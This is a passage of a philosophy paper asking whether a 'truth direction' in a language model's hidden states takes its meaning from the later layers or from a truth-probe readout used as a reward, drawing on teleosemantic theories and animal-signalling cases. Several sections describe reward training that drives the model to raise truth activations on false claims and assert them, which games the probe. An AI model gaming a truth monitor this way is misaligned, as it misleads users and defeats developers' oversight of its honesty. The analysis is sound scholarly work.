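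The readout also depends on the producer, because it gives sensible scores only if the earlier layers keep producing hidden states like those in the labelled set. But the earlier layers don't depend on the readout working properly, since a high score changes their weights in the same way whether the claim was true or false. Once reward training begins, the readout's vector stays fixed, so the readout and the earlier layers don't develop together.

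This verdict depends on how developers run the training. Suppose they refit the readout on newly labelled claims after every hundred updates. Raising the activation on false claims would then increase the reward only until the next refit, and the lasting way to earn a high score would be to make true claims. Producer and readout would each adjust to the other, and they would share at least a partial common interest in Artiga's sense. The view that later layers alone fix the content is therefore strongest when the readout never changes.

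A harder problem is that the later layers might work without the direction tracking truth. Language models first learn to predict text, so the later layers succeed if they predict the next words correctly. If Mallory's conclusion about embeddings carries over, the direction might originally have meant "this text will go on to treat the claim as correct". That usually coincides with truth in an encyclopaedia, but not in a collection of popular misconceptions. To argue that the direction means "this claim is true", a supporter of the view has to point to training that selected for accuracy itself, such as a stage that rewarded correct answers.

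Reward training raises the same difficulty because it also changes the later layers. If asserting that Sydney is the capital earns a high score, training strengthens the weights that led the later layers to assert it. The producer and the later layers still cooperate, but the high score explains their recent success. The cooperation condition identifies the later layers as the consumer without showing that their success still depends on the same conditions as before. On this view, the Sydney activation is still false only if the earlier history matters more than the recent history, or if accuracy continues to affect training alongside the readout.

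### Further demands on a consumer

The philosopher Rosa Cao asks more of a consumer than Artiga does. She requires competence, which is the ability to benefit from the environment by acting on signals, and some flexibility in how the receiver responds to a signal. Artiga, in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, reports that Cao counts only agents as receivers, meaning things whose own actions influence how they fare.

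A readout that maps activation to reward in a fixed way isn't competent in this sense. It affects the world by changing the network's weights, but nothing that follows makes the readout better or worse off. Its vector wouldn't change even if it scored every claim wrongly for a million updates. The readout also lacks flexibility if this means responding differently to the same signal on different occasions, because an activation of 2 always produces a reward of 2. On a weaker reading, flexibility requires only that a different response to the signal could have developed. The readout meets this requirement because developers could have fitted another vector or rewarded low activations.

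Other philosophical work on consumers starts from the worry that producers and consumers are too easy to find. In a flintlock pistol, the trigger mechanism produces a spark and the powder consumes it, but the spark doesn't seem to represent anything to the powder. The hormone vasopressin, which makes the kidneys retain water when the blood is too concentrated, also looks more like a link in a causal chain than a message. This work therefore proposes looking for an *active* consumer, one that does more than pass an effect along.

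The most careful version of the proposal compares two mechanisms. One is the smallest mechanism that has the function of reacting differently when the representation occurs. The other is the smallest mechanism that generates some behaviour that the representation causes. The condition is that neither mechanism is part of the other. An ant that detects a nestmate's alarm chemical meets this condition, because the motor system that makes it run towards the source also makes it run on many other occasions. The condition is meant to be sufficient for representation when there is already a producer and a consumer, so a state that fails it may still represent something.

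Whether the readout passes depends on which behaviour we choose. If the behaviour is issuing a number, a single dot product both responds to the activation and generates the number, so the readout is as passive as the gunpowder. If the behaviour is changing the network's weights, a separate program, the optimiser, generates it. The optimiser could make the same kind of change in response to any other score, such as one for code that runs, so the readout and the optimiser together would pass.

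The later layers get the same mixed result. A single layer that multiplies the hidden state by W responds to the direction and produces its output in one operation. But if the behaviour is writing "possibly", the parts that respond to the truth direction can be separate from the parts that produce the word, which the model also writes for other reasons. When the later layers and the readout are judged by behaviours of similar scope, either both meet the demand for an active consumer or both fail it. That demand therefore gives little reason to favour the later layers, whereas Cao's demand for competence clearly counts against the readout.

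### Fireflies that signal without cooperating

The main objection to this view is that signals may not need cooperation. Kim Sterelny raised it against Millikan's theory, and Ulrich Stegmann developed it using predatory fireflies. *Photuris versicolor* females lure and eat males of several *Photinus* species. When a hungry female sees a male's courtship flash, she replies with the flash that a willing female of his species would give, and he approaches.

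The lure seems to be a signal with the false content "female willing to mate". But predator and prey have no common interest, so condition 2 fails. Condition 1a also fails, because selection kept the predator's flashing for bringing her prey, which didn't require a willing *Photinus* female to be present. In *The Content of Animal Signals*, Stegmann (2018) therefore drops the cooperation requirement and holds that receivers determine content. *A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals* adds that Sterelny's alternative, which also doesn't require cooperation, sometimes assigns the wrong content.

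Artiga offers three replies without choosing between them. The simplest is that the lure is not a signal and means nothing, but the male mistakes it for one. Artiga compares the lure to the larvae of a blister beetle, which form a clump that looks and smells like a female bee. Male bees try to mate with the clump and carry the larvae away. We can explain this without saying that the clump is a female bee. This reply also groups the lure with camouflage, which works by making other animals misidentify something, as when sea dragons resemble seaweed.

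Alternatively, the lure may inherit its meaning. Predators' flashes match those of real females in brightness and timing, and if the females' flashes changed, selection would push the predators' flashes to follow. Artiga argues that this kind of copying makes them all signals of one type, whose meaning comes from the cooperation between *Photinus* females and males. Stegmann had objected that the lure is not a copy in Millikan's sense, which requires a direct causal link like the one between a person's "hello" and a parrot's. Artiga answers with the example of sticklebacks, fish that learn to fear pike from minnows that have encountered pike, and then pass the fear on to other minnows. Biologists would call this copying even though it is less direct than a parrot's. Artiga adds that anyone who thinks the lure means the same as a real female's flash, as Stegmann does, already has to treat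 them as one type.

Artiga's most radical reply applies the idea of copying to the mechanisms that produce the flashes. If the light-producing mechanisms of predators and *Photinus* females count as one kind, that kind does have a partial common interest with the males' response. The predators don't change the kind's function, because only the real females' flashes help explain why the system exists. Oddly, the predator's mechanism then fails at one of its functions whenever it helps her catch prey. Artiga accepts this because producing a false representation is already a failure of that sort.

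A producer that gets reward for high activations on false claims resembles the predatory firefly in that its weights grow stronger by triggering a response appropriate only to a true claim. But its history resembles that of the *Photinus* female, because the same earlier layers once produced activations that helped the later layers. The same weights, after some adjustment, produce both the old and the new activations, so no one has to argue that the new ones copy the old.

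Withrington's *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* describes an infection that may be a closer comparison. The fungus *Massospora* makes male cicadas flick their wings like females that are ready to mate, which attracts other males and spreads the fungus. It does this by triggering a signalling mechanism that males already have but normally don't use. According to Withrington, neither these signals nor the fireflies' lures count as true on Millikan's account. By analogy, reward training would be an outside influence that makes an established producer send its signal in the wrong cases, and the high activation for Sydney would be false.

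The comparison holds better early in reward training than late. The fungus does not explain why cicadas have a wing-flick signal, and Artiga's most radical reply depends on the predators contributing nothing to the firefly system's existence. Reward training, by contrast, permanently changes the producer. After enough updates, the earlier layers write what they do in large part because high activations on false claims were rewarded, although the later layers' tendency to assert claims with high activations may still come from earlier training.

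The readout can also play the male firefly's role in the analogy. Developers fitted it to activations that went with true claims, much as males evolved their response among real females, and it still responds when the activations are misleading. So the firefly case doesn't by itself favour the later layers over the readout.

### The whole network as the only consumer

Cao's demands help exclude the readout, but they may also exclude each later layer. She applied them to neurons and found that a single neuron's world consists almost entirely of other cells. In a passage quoted in Hutto and Myin's *Evolving Enactivism*, she calls this world "claustrophobically small" and suggests that a signal within it represents something like "I'm active!" Larger groups of neurons have a similar problem, because other brain areas stand between them and the muscles. Cao considers the whole organism the clearest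 user of meaningful information.

A single layer of a language model is in much the same position. It receives numbers from other layers and passes numbers on. Even the last layer only supplies probabilities, from which a separate program picks a word. By Cao's standard, neither the later layers nor the readout would count as a consumer, and only the whole network would. Hutto and Myin go further, denying that any part of the brain has content. On their account, brain activity is sensitive to features of the world without representing them, and one could describe a truth direction in the same way.

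Artiga replies that these difficulties come mostly from Cao's version of the theory, in which a receiver has to be an agent. The standard version requires only that sender and receiver have the right functions, and parts of a brain can acquire functions. For example, the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together, which makes the same pattern of signalling more likely in future. The weights of a layer change in a comparable way. But if Artiga is right that a consumer doesn't need to be competent in Cao's sense, the readout's lack of competence is no longer a reason to exclude it, and the argument for excluding it depends on the cooperation condition alone.

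Without agency as a guide, the consumer's boundaries may seem arbitrary. Artiga discusses the same worry about brains, where the receiver might be area A, A and B together, or a larger region. Neuroscientists settle such questions with evidence. On one hypothesis about face perception, the occipital face area detects faces and sends the result to the fusiform face area. Some patients with damage to the occipital area can still recognise that something is a face, which counts against the hypothesis. Researchers can similarly disable layers of a network to find out which ones depend on the truth direction.

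A receiver can also combine several signals. Artiga cites a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms with four possible states of the world and two senders. One sender can tell only whether the state is among the first two or the last two, and the other only whether its number is odd or even. The receiver needs both signals to choose the right action, and Skyrms found evidence that such a system can evolve. So later layers that combine the truth direction with dozens of others could still be its consumers.

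If one accepts Cao's standard anyway, the answer depends on what counts as part of the whole system. An animal's reward circuits are inside its body, so they count as part of the consumer if that is the whole animal. The readout could likewise be part of the consumer if the whole system is the network, the readout and the optimiser together. The cooperation condition gives a reason to exclude the readout. Animals' reward circuits evolved along with the rest of the body, and circuits that rewarded the wrong things tended to harm the animals that had them. A frozen readout is under no similar selection pressure during training, however much its rewards damage the network's accuracy.

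## The view that the reward readout fixes the content

A rival view also holds that functions come from selection, but it drops the cooperation condition. On this view, the process that did the selecting should matter most. During reward training, the readout does the selecting. The earlier layers come to write +2 for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" because the readout gives more reward for high activations, so on this view the readout determines what the +2 means.

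### Selection by reward

The closest precedent is the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of how reward gives content to states in animals. As Buckner explains in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, the theory separates a behaviour's triggering cause, which sets it off on a given occasion, from its structuring cause, which explains why that trigger has that effect. Suppose a bird has a neural state that usually occurs when a fly is near. Snapping at those moments brings food, which strengthens the link between the state and the snapping. The state is the triggering cause, and the past food rewards are the structuring cause. For Dretske, the state represents a fly because its correlation with flies explains why learning put it in control of the snapping.

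In the running example, a high activation triggers a flat assertion through the later layers, while the readout's rewards are part of the structuring cause. A follower of Dretske therefore has a reason to think that the readout, rather than the later layers, fixes the content.

However, the bird gets food only if there is a fly, so the correlation between its state and its reward depends on the world. With live activations, the network gets its reward whenever the activation is high, whatever the facts about Australia, because the developers defined the reward that way.

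The view therefore has two versions. On the *reward reading*, a high activation means "this output earns reward". On the *purpose reading*, it means whatever must be true for the reward to serve the readout's purpose, presumably "this claim is true". The appeal to selection supports the reward reading more directly, but the purpose reading makes it easier to say that the Sydney activation is wrong.

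### What human feedback can establish

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that training on human feedback can give a language model's internal states functions that concern the world. They ask whether the vectors inside a model that has seen only text can be about dogs or uranium, independently of how people interpret them. In a later blog post, they summarise their answer as two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and selection must have favoured the state because it carried that information.

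Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models meet the first condition fairly easily, because the people who wrote the text live in the world. Most people, likewise, know about enriched uranium only from others. The second condition is harder to meet. A model's immediate task, or *proximate function*, is to predict the next piece of text, and success at this depends only on text. They therefore look for an *ultimate function*, a broader goal that the model achieves by predicting text.

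The clearest example offered for this view is a simplified case of training on human preferences. Judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Training makes the preferred answers more likely and the others less likely. Whether an internal state helps the model succeed now depends on the facts as well as on patterns in text. States that help produce accurate answers persist because they carry information about the facts, so they acquire the function of carrying it. The model can still make mistakes, since a state can have this function and sometimes fail to perform it.

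Grindrod objects that it would be odd for a relatively marginal procedure at the end of training to determine whether something has meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a procedure can add little to a model's abilities and still introduce a new standard of success. Someone who thinks the readout fixes the content can use the same reply, because training on a readout may also be brief.

Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that whatever computes the reward fixes the content. The judges in their example compare answers with the facts, whereas a readout on live activations gives the same reward for +2 on a false claim as for +2 on a true one. A defender of the view therefore has to show that truth still helps explain which weights training kept. The defender also has to connect the selection to one direction, because human feedback acts on whole answers and the argument assigns functions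 to internal states without identifying a particular one. Finally, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the system itself must use a representation for the information it carries. In their example the judges select and the model uses the representation, so a defender has to explain why the selector alone should fix the content.

A readout on a frozen copy comes closest to Coelho Mollo and Millière's case. In the usual form of training on human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict people's judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. They still count this kind of training as a source of functions that concern the world, even though the reward model can be wrong. A truth probe on a frozen copy is similar because its vector comes from people's labels. Training cannot raise the copy's score for a fixed sentence about Sydney, so truth helps explain the rewards as long as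 the copy's scores track it.

### Which stretch of history counts

Training had shaped the truth direction before anyone attached a readout to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively argue that predicting text can by itself produce functions that concern something beyond text, at least in narrow domains. They cite a network that learned to predict moves from transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its hidden states that encoded whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces or held an opponent's. When they edited the hidden state to change a square's owner, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. If earlier training gave the truth direction a similar function, that function competes with any the readout gives it.

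According to a theory based on original selection, the direction keeps the function that explains why it first arose. If that function was tracking truth, the high activation for Sydney is an error no matter how long the reward training lasts.

Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, reviews the reasons for not looking so far back. Feathers may have spread because they kept animals warm, and bones may have begun as stores of phosphate. Some eels may have used their electric organs to sense prey before they could stun it. In each case, the original benefit would not be what the trait is for now. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed the *modern-history theory*, on which a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the recent past. Much of this recent selection only maintains a trait, by removing worse variants as they appear. The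 theory also explains why flight is not a function of penguins' flippers, even though selection once favoured their ancestors' forelimbs for flying (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Applied to the direction, the modern-history theory appears to favour the readout, because reward training is the most recent selection. But the result depends on when the "recent" period begins. Suppose that in the first of two phases of reward training, the probability that the model names Canberra rises from 0.6 to 0.8, while the activations stay at +2 for Canberra and −2 for Sydney. The expected reward rises from 0.4 to 1.2. In the second phase, the probability stays at 0.8 but the activation for Sydney rises to +2, which raises the expected reward to 2. Each phase adds 0.8, so greater accuracy explains half of the gain if the recent period covers all of reward training, but none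 of it if the period covers only the second phase.

Godfrey-Smith does not say how recent the selection has to be, but Paul Griffiths, who defends a similar theory, proposes a period long enough for a useless trait to regress noticeably, given the usual mutation rate and population size. The nearest equivalent in a network may be weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each update shrinks a weight by one part in a million. A weight that nothing else supports would take about 693,000 updates to halve, and 1,000 updates of reward training would shrink it by only 0.1%. By this measure, the recent past probably extends back before reward training began.

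Other updates can overwrite a useless weight much faster than decay shrinks it, so the true period may be shorter. Reward can also produce new effects quickly. In Fel and colleagues' arithmetic game, 150 updates ruined the original probe's accuracy. Griffiths allows a trait to have more than one function, so on his version the direction may have both an older function of tracking truth and a newer one of raising the score.

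Schwartz's main objection to the modern-history theory is that useful traits can persist without recent selection for their usefulness. There may be no worse variants for selection to remove, or the organisms with worse variants may die for an unrelated reason. Researchers studying the *Syk* gene's role in the immune system of mice found that most mice without the gene died before or just after birth, apparently because their blood vessels did not develop properly. Selection may therefore maintain the gene for its effect on blood vessels, even though it also helps the immune system.

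Reward training can produce the first of these situations. If developers standardise scores within each group of attempts, as Fel and colleagues did, and every attempt scores 2, then every standardised score is zero and the scores don't change the weights. A direction that always earned the maximum reward would not be selected for earning it, so on the modern-history theory it could eventually lose that function.

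Schwartz proposes a "continuing usefulness" account instead. For a trait to have a function, selection must have favoured it for some effect, perhaps long ago, and that effect must recently have made an important contribution to survival and reproduction. Selection need not have acted recently. Naked mole rats' eyes have lost the function of sight because they no longer help the animals see.

For the truth direction, this account depends on whether tracking truth still helps preserve the relevant weights during reward training. It may if the developers also reward correct answers, or if they penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Such a penalty is common in training on human feedback, but it preserves old mistakes along with old correct answers. If only the readout's score affects training, a high activation on a true claim helps no more than one on a false claim.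 Tracking truth then fails the test of recent usefulness, which supports the view that the direction represents reward.

### Where learning is heading

Buckner doubts that history can settle content at all. The bird's state may have been correlated with houseflies, flies, prey, and small dark moving specks, all of which were associated with food to some degree, so reward cannot determine which of them the state represents. Requiring a perfect correlation during learning would narrow the options, but it would also unrealistically rule out mistakes while the bird was learning.

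On Buckner's alternative, a representation's content is whatever the representation tends to track more reliably as a predictive learning system revises it in response to prediction errors. Wax fruit may sometimes trigger a person's concept of an apple, but the concept is still about apples if the person tends to discover such mistakes and revise the concept to track apples more reliably.

This forward-looking theory doesn't support the view that the direction represents reward, even though the reward determines where training is heading. If the reward equals the activation, the activation already carries complete information about the reward, so learning can't make it more informative.

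Training can reduce the information that the activation carries about truth. If half of the claims are true, and the activation is +2 for true claims and −2 for false ones, it carries 1 bit. Once training has raised every activation to +2, it carries none. The forward-looking theory would support the reading "this claim is true" only if something corrected the activations over time, for instance if the developers kept labelling new claims and refitting the readout.

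Buckner's theory also assigns content at the level of the whole agent and relies on the agent's own ability to detect its errors. A fixed readout cannot detect that Sydney isn't the capital. Pretraining fits the theory better because the network learns from failed predictions, though only about text.

### Functions from designers

The purpose reading needs an account of where the readout's purpose comes from. It may come from the intentions of the people who built the readout. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes that AI systems have *deployment functions*, which depend on what people design, deploy or use them to do. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is one of its functions, even if its training only taught it to predict text.

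Extending this to a part of the network is harder, because engineers usually do not know what the parts do. Another philosopher, Hurshman, concludes that the parts of opaque networks have no functions that derive from intentions. The abstract responds with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals serve that purpose by forming the plates. In general, a part has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

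Functions of this kind can differ from those a network's states acquire in training. In the running example, the developers use the readout to make the model more accurate, and the direction helps by being active on true claims. They deploy the model to answer questions, and the direction helps by marking true claims for the later layers. If the developers' purposes fix the content, the +2 for Sydney is a mistake for both the readout and the later layers, even though training produced it by rewarding high activations. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues that deployment functions suit research on the insides of models, because researchers mostly want to explain how the parts contribute to the tasks people now use a model for.

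The account works less well after severe changes. As long as the direction still tracks truth on most claims, the Sydney activation is a malfunction. But if the direction ends up at +2 for every claim and the model answers questions by other means, the direction contributes nothing by tracking truth, so under the definition it seems to have no truth-tracking function to fail at. According to the abstract, a malfunctioning part fails to make its characteristic contribution, but without appealing to history, it is hard to say what is characteristic of a direction that exists in only one network.

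Designers' intentions are also the wrong starting point for some philosophical purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of where meaning originally comes from would be circular if it relied on functions that depend on intentions, because intentions already have content. If design fixes the direction's content, that content is more like a fuel gauge's, which has meaning because people gave the gauge a use. This matters for deciding whether a network's states mean anything independently of people, but it matters less to a developer who wants to know whether a high activation is wrong.

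The readout may also have a purpose that doesn't depend on intentions, because fitting arguably gave the vector **v** the selected-effect function of separating true claims from false ones. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Nicholas Shea's theory of representation lets functions come from learning, design and the stabilisation of successful behaviour.

### Can a rewarded activation be mistaken?

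If the direction's function is to score high, a high activation never seems to be a mistake. Suppose a high activation means "this output earns reward" and the readout uses live activations. The readout then makes this true by issuing the reward, so the activation for Sydney is as correct as the one for Canberra. Many philosophers think a state can represent something only if it can be wrong, so on their view this state would not represent anything.

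With a frozen copy, some error is possible, because the trained network's activation could be +2 for a sentence that the copy scores at −2. The content would then be something like "text that the copy's probe scores highly", which is not an ordinary human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that models have such "alien" contents, since a model may track whatever matters for prediction, reward or control.

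A better reply distinguishes the effect that earns the reward from the condition under which rewarding that effect serves the readout's purpose. Similarly, the content of the vervets' leopard call is the condition under which climbing helps. The readout responds by issuing a reward, and its purpose is to make the model more accurate.

In the running example, a short calculation shows when the reward serves that purpose. Let *p* be the probability that the model names Canberra and *z* the logarithm of the odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the rewards for the two answers are *R*_C and *R*_S, the expected reward changes with *z* at the rate

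*p*(1 − *p*)(*R*_C − *R*_S)

With *p* = 0.6 and rewards of 2 and −2, this rate is 0.24 × 4 = 0.96, so training pushes the model towards Canberra. If Sydney also earns 2, the rate falls to zero. Rewarding the Sydney claim therefore defeats the readout's purpose, and on the purpose reading, the activation that earned the reward is false.

This reply makes error possible, but it makes the view much less distinctive. The direction now means "this claim is true", and the view that the later layers fix the content gives it the same meaning if those layers need it to track truth. The two views differ only when the readout has another purpose. For example, if developers fitted the readout to detect claims that a company's lawyers had approved, a high activation would mean "approved" on the purpose reading, whatever the later layers needed.

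The reply also changes where the readout's function comes from. The original argument based the function on the readout's effect on the network, whereas the reply bases it on the designers' purpose or the fitting of **v**. These two sources are more closely related if the developers train models with several readouts and keep the readout that most improves accuracy. The readout's effect on the network then helps explain why the developers kept it, and that explanation involves truth.

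### After the readout is gone

According to historical theories, the readout can still determine what an activation means after developers remove it, as they usually do once training ends, because past selection still counts. The judges who supplied human feedback and the pretraining text are also absent by then. If absence cancelled a function, the network would also lose the functions that the later-layers view relies on.

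Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to show how much history matters on their account. One model goes through pretraining and preference tuning, while another goes through only pretraining but by coincidence ends up with exactly the same weights. If a state in the first model got its connection to the world from preference tuning, the same state in the second model lacks that connection. By the same reasoning, the +2 for Sydney could have different contents in two identical networks if only one of them had been trained on a readout.

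The answer is weaker on Schwartz's account, which requires recent usefulness as well as past selection. After release, a high score no longer helps the network, because nothing computes the score. Accurate answers can still help it, for example if users abandon inaccurate models. Raising the score would then be a lost function, like sight in the mole rat, while tracking truth could still be a current function.

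The modern-history theory is harder to apply. If the weights stay fixed after release, reward training remains the latest process that shaped them, even years later. But if developers later keep some models and retire others, this newer round of selection may favour accuracy over the old score.

### When the readout never acts on the direction

With a stopped gradient, training reaches the earlier layers only through the later layers, so the readout seems to select texts and not activations.

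Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument suggests the reply that a readout can help give an internal state its function without acting on that state directly. Human judges see only a model's answers, but their preferences still select the internal states that help produce the preferred answers. Natural selection also works indirectly, favouring good hearts by favouring the animals that have them.

But the state that gets the function may not be the one the readout reads. Suppose a readout scores only h₂, the unread number in the earlier worked example, and h₂ is higher when the model writes in a confident tone. With a stopped gradient, training makes confident answers more likely and strengthens the weights that produce them. Since h₂ has no effect on the text, training has no tendency to change h₂ through such an effect. The readout would then help fix the function of the directions that control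 tone, but give no function to the direction it reads.

If the later layers do use the direction, training can select it for its effect on the text, in which case the readout and the later layers both help determine the direction's function.

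## Views on which neither consumer decides alone

If training can select the direction through the readout and the later layers together, a theory of content doesn't have to choose between these two consumers. It could assign the direction a separate content for each consumer, or only the content that suits both. It could also ignore the consumers and base the content on what the earlier layers respond to, or combine the gains of the producer and the consumers in one measure.

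### A content for each user

Stegmann defines a signal's content relative to its receiver. A signal means X to a receiver if the receiver responds to it and acquired that response because earlier signals of the same kind occurred together with X. The receiver can acquire the response through evolution or learning, and one co-occurrence can be enough, as in one-trial learning. The definition doesn't mention the producer, so a predatory firefly's lure can mean "female" to the male that sees it.

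In the running example, the readout gives high scores to high activations because developers fitted it to labelled claims, among which high activations went with true ones. A frozen readout learns nothing during reward training, so for the readout the direction still means "this claim is true", however many false claims come to have high activations. The later layers keep learning, so if training rewards false claims, more and more of their response will have been learned from activations that did not go with truth. Applied this way, Stegmann's account suggests that the content is more likely to change for the later layers than for the readout, even though the readout causes the change.

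Stegmann sees an advantage in the fact that researchers can test such claims by finding out how a receiver acquired its response. This is easier for a readout than for a firefly, because developers usually have the whole labelled dataset. However, Stegmann admits that it can be hard to say exactly under which condition a receiver acquired a response. If the true claims in the dataset came from an encyclopaedia and the false ones from a chat forum, high activations may have correlated with truth, the label "true" and an encyclopaedic style.

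In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) also allows one state to have two contents. Shea does not rely on a special consumer to fix them, partly because the brain's many loops make such a consumer hard to identify. In the cases relevant here, Shea takes a state's content to be the correlation that directly explains how the whole system performs the tasks that evolution or learning has stabilised.

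Different uses of the same state can rely on different correlations. When a chicken sees a predator, its call warns other chickens and also shows the predator that it has been seen. Similarly, in the worm *C. elegans*, pressure at the front end triggers a reflex that stabilises the worm's position. The signal that drives the worm forward also cancels this reflex, which would otherwise get in the way. For the motor system, the signal means roughly "move forward", and for the reflex mechanism it means "the animal is moving forward".

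Shea adds that the second use may sometimes involve a separate copy of the signal, in which case there are two states with one content each. A readout on a frozen copy is like this. Even when the readout reads live activations, its use matters on Shea's account only if the readout is part of the system that performs the task.

Making content relative to users gives the direction too many contents. Anyone who fits a probe creates another receiver with an acquired response. Suppose a researcher fits a probe to separate claims about geography from claims about chemistry, and the geography claims happen to have higher activations along the truth direction. On Stegmann's account, the direction then means "geography" to that probe. The account also covers cues, which no producer makes for the receiver, so it can't exclude the probe on the ground that the network never signalled to it. Whether the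 +2 for Sydney is a mistake then depends on the user.

Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, argues that a theory can leave several candidate contents for one state and still describe it correctly. Each content must set a standard that the state can violate, explain the behaviour the state leads to, and match what the state normally indicates. Bergman considers a single consumer, but these requirements could also rule out candidates when there are several. "Geography" doesn't explain anything the network does. "This output earns reward" sets no standard that a live activation could violate. "This claim is true" meets all the requirements if earlier training selected the direction for tracking truth. Bergman's defence therefore allows several contents in principle, but it gives little support to the reward reading.

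### What every use needs

A stricter approach gives the direction only the content that all its consumers need. In a passage that Withrington quotes, Millikan says that a sign's content is what the sign has to correspond to for the consumer to perform its tasks in the normal way. She is discussing one consumer with several tasks, so applying this idea to several consumers, including ones whose needs conflict, goes beyond what she says there.

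Suppose one later layer uses the direction to control whether the model hedges, and another uses it to control whether the model corrects the user. An unhedged assertion succeeds if the claim is true, and a correction succeeds if the claim is true and the user has denied it. Both require the claim to be true, so the direction's content is that the claim is true. The layer that controls corrections reads whether the user has denied the claim from elsewhere in the hidden state.

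Shea's discussion of the number sense supports looking for a common content in cases like this. People can roughly judge how many objects, tones or flashes they have just perceived. Activity in one part of the brain rises with the number, whatever the kind of item. Some other state must record the kind, since people reach towards objects and turn towards sounds. People can also compare a number of tones with a number of objects. The simplest explanation is that the activity represents number in every case, rather than "this many tones" for some uses and "this many objects" for others.

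The uses of the number sense do not compete, but the uses of the truth direction can. Developers fitted a readout to this direction to detect claims approved by a company's lawyers. A high activation serves the later layers if the claim is true, and it serves the readout if the claim is approved. The strongest condition that holds whenever either use succeeds is "true or approved". One could instead choose the condition under which both uses succeed, which is "true and approved".

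| Claim with a high activation | Serves the later layers | Serves the readout | If the content is "true or approved" | If the content is "true and approved" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and approved | Yes | Yes | Correct | Correct |
| True, not approved | Yes | No | Correct | Mistaken |
| False, approved | No | Yes | Correct | Mistaken |
| False, not approved | No | No | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Joining the two consumers' conditions with "or" or "and" doesn't work well. If the content is "true or approved", a high activation is correct for a false claim that the lawyers passed, even though it makes the model assert that claim. If the content is "true and approved", a high activation is mistaken for a true claim that the lawyers never saw, even though the later layers respond to it as they should. When one consumer needs truth and the other needs falsehood, a high activation is always correct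 under "true or false" and always mistaken under "true and false".

A readout that rewards live activations regardless of the facts causes a worse problem. The only condition it shares with the later layers is one that always holds, so the direction would lose its content as soon as someone attached the readout, before any weight changed. A defender could count only uses that helped select the direction, but the readout becomes one of those uses once reward training starts. The defender could instead ignore uses that don't depend on the facts, but then only the later layers would count, and the approach would no longer be an alternative to the view that they fix the content.

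One can also accept the result and say that a direction means very little when its consumers conflict. This describes a severe conflict accurately, but it leaves the direction without content in the cases where developers most need to know whether an activation is wrong.

### What the producer responds to

Frogs snap at small moving objects, which in their habitat are mostly insects. Millikan suggested that the state that triggers the snap represents an edible bug, because only edible bugs make snapping worthwhile. Neander ties the state's content to what its producer, the frog's visual system, has the function of responding to. That system responds to size, shade and movement and can't detect whether a thing is edible, so the state means something like "small, dark, moving thing". On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no perceptual error, even though the pellet isn't food.

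Withrington presents this as part of a wider objection that theories based only on benefit assign contents beyond an animal's perceptual abilities. One example is a thought experiment by the philosopher Paul Pietroski about animals called kimus. One kimu is born with a liking for red and climbs a hill each morning to see the sunrise, which keeps it away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Its descendants flourish for the same reason. A theory based only on benefit implies that the state that draws them uphill means "no predators there", though kimus can't recognise a predator.

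The earlier layers of a language model may be in a similar position. Suppose careful writers tend to make true claims and to write formal prose, and the earlier layers raise the activation in response to formal prose. The later layers benefit because formally worded claims are usually true. A consumer-based theory gives the direction the content "this claim is true", while a producer-based theory gives it "this text is formal". Stegmann recognises that receiver-based theories are awkward in cases like this, where a signal responds to something that only shares a cause with its supposed content. Researchers could check for the problem by giving the model informal truths and formal falsehoods.

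On a producer-based theory, a high activation for a false but formally worded claim about Sydney could be correct, because the function of the earlier layers would be to produce high activations for formal wording. The false assertion would then result from relying on style as a sign of truth. This separates a failure to detect style from a failure of the assumption that style indicates truth, and the two failures need different repairs.

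Even if we focus on the producer, the users are still part of the explanation. Training gave the earlier layers the function of responding to formal prose only because of what that response did for the later layers or for the readout's score. On a producer-based theory, the response itself can still fix the content, with the users explaining only why the response exists.

Withrington combines the two approaches. A signal's content must be both a normal cause of the signal and a condition under which the receiver's response is beneficial. To cover signals about the sender, Withrington allows causes that aren't perceptual, such as the bodily changes that make a male ready to mate. This view would exclude "no predators there" for the kimus, but it may also exclude truth as the content for some claims. People wrote that Canberra is the capital because it is, and their writing shaped the network.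 The truth of "17 × 23 = 391" does not cause anything in the same way. For arithmetic, the content might have to be something like "the usual method gives this answer".

A purely producer-based theory doesn't account for how a direction is used. Two networks could share the same earlier layers and the same training history for those layers. In one, later layers make the model assert a claim when the activation is high, while in the other someone has reversed the later layers' response, so the model denies the claim. The theory gives the direction the same content in both. That may be right, since the second network could be misusing an accurate state, but then the content can't explain on its own why one network succeeds and the other fails.

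### Shea's information condition

In 2007, Shea proposed keeping Millikan's consumer and adding a requirement about the input, because he worried that explanations of success would otherwise be circular. We often explain success by saying that a true representation caused it, as when a model answers correctly because it represented a claim's truth. But if a state represents truth only because its effects succeed when the claim is true, we seem to be explaining success by success, like saying that a pill puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Shea accepts that the explanation rules out luck or outside help, but considers it thin.

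Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, sets out the revised theory as a list of conditions. A state R has content C if:

- R stands between a cooperating producer and consumer.
- R carries information about C.
- R's having carried that information helps to explain, in evolutionary terms, why the system exists.
- C is the condition under which the consumer's response to R succeeded in the past.

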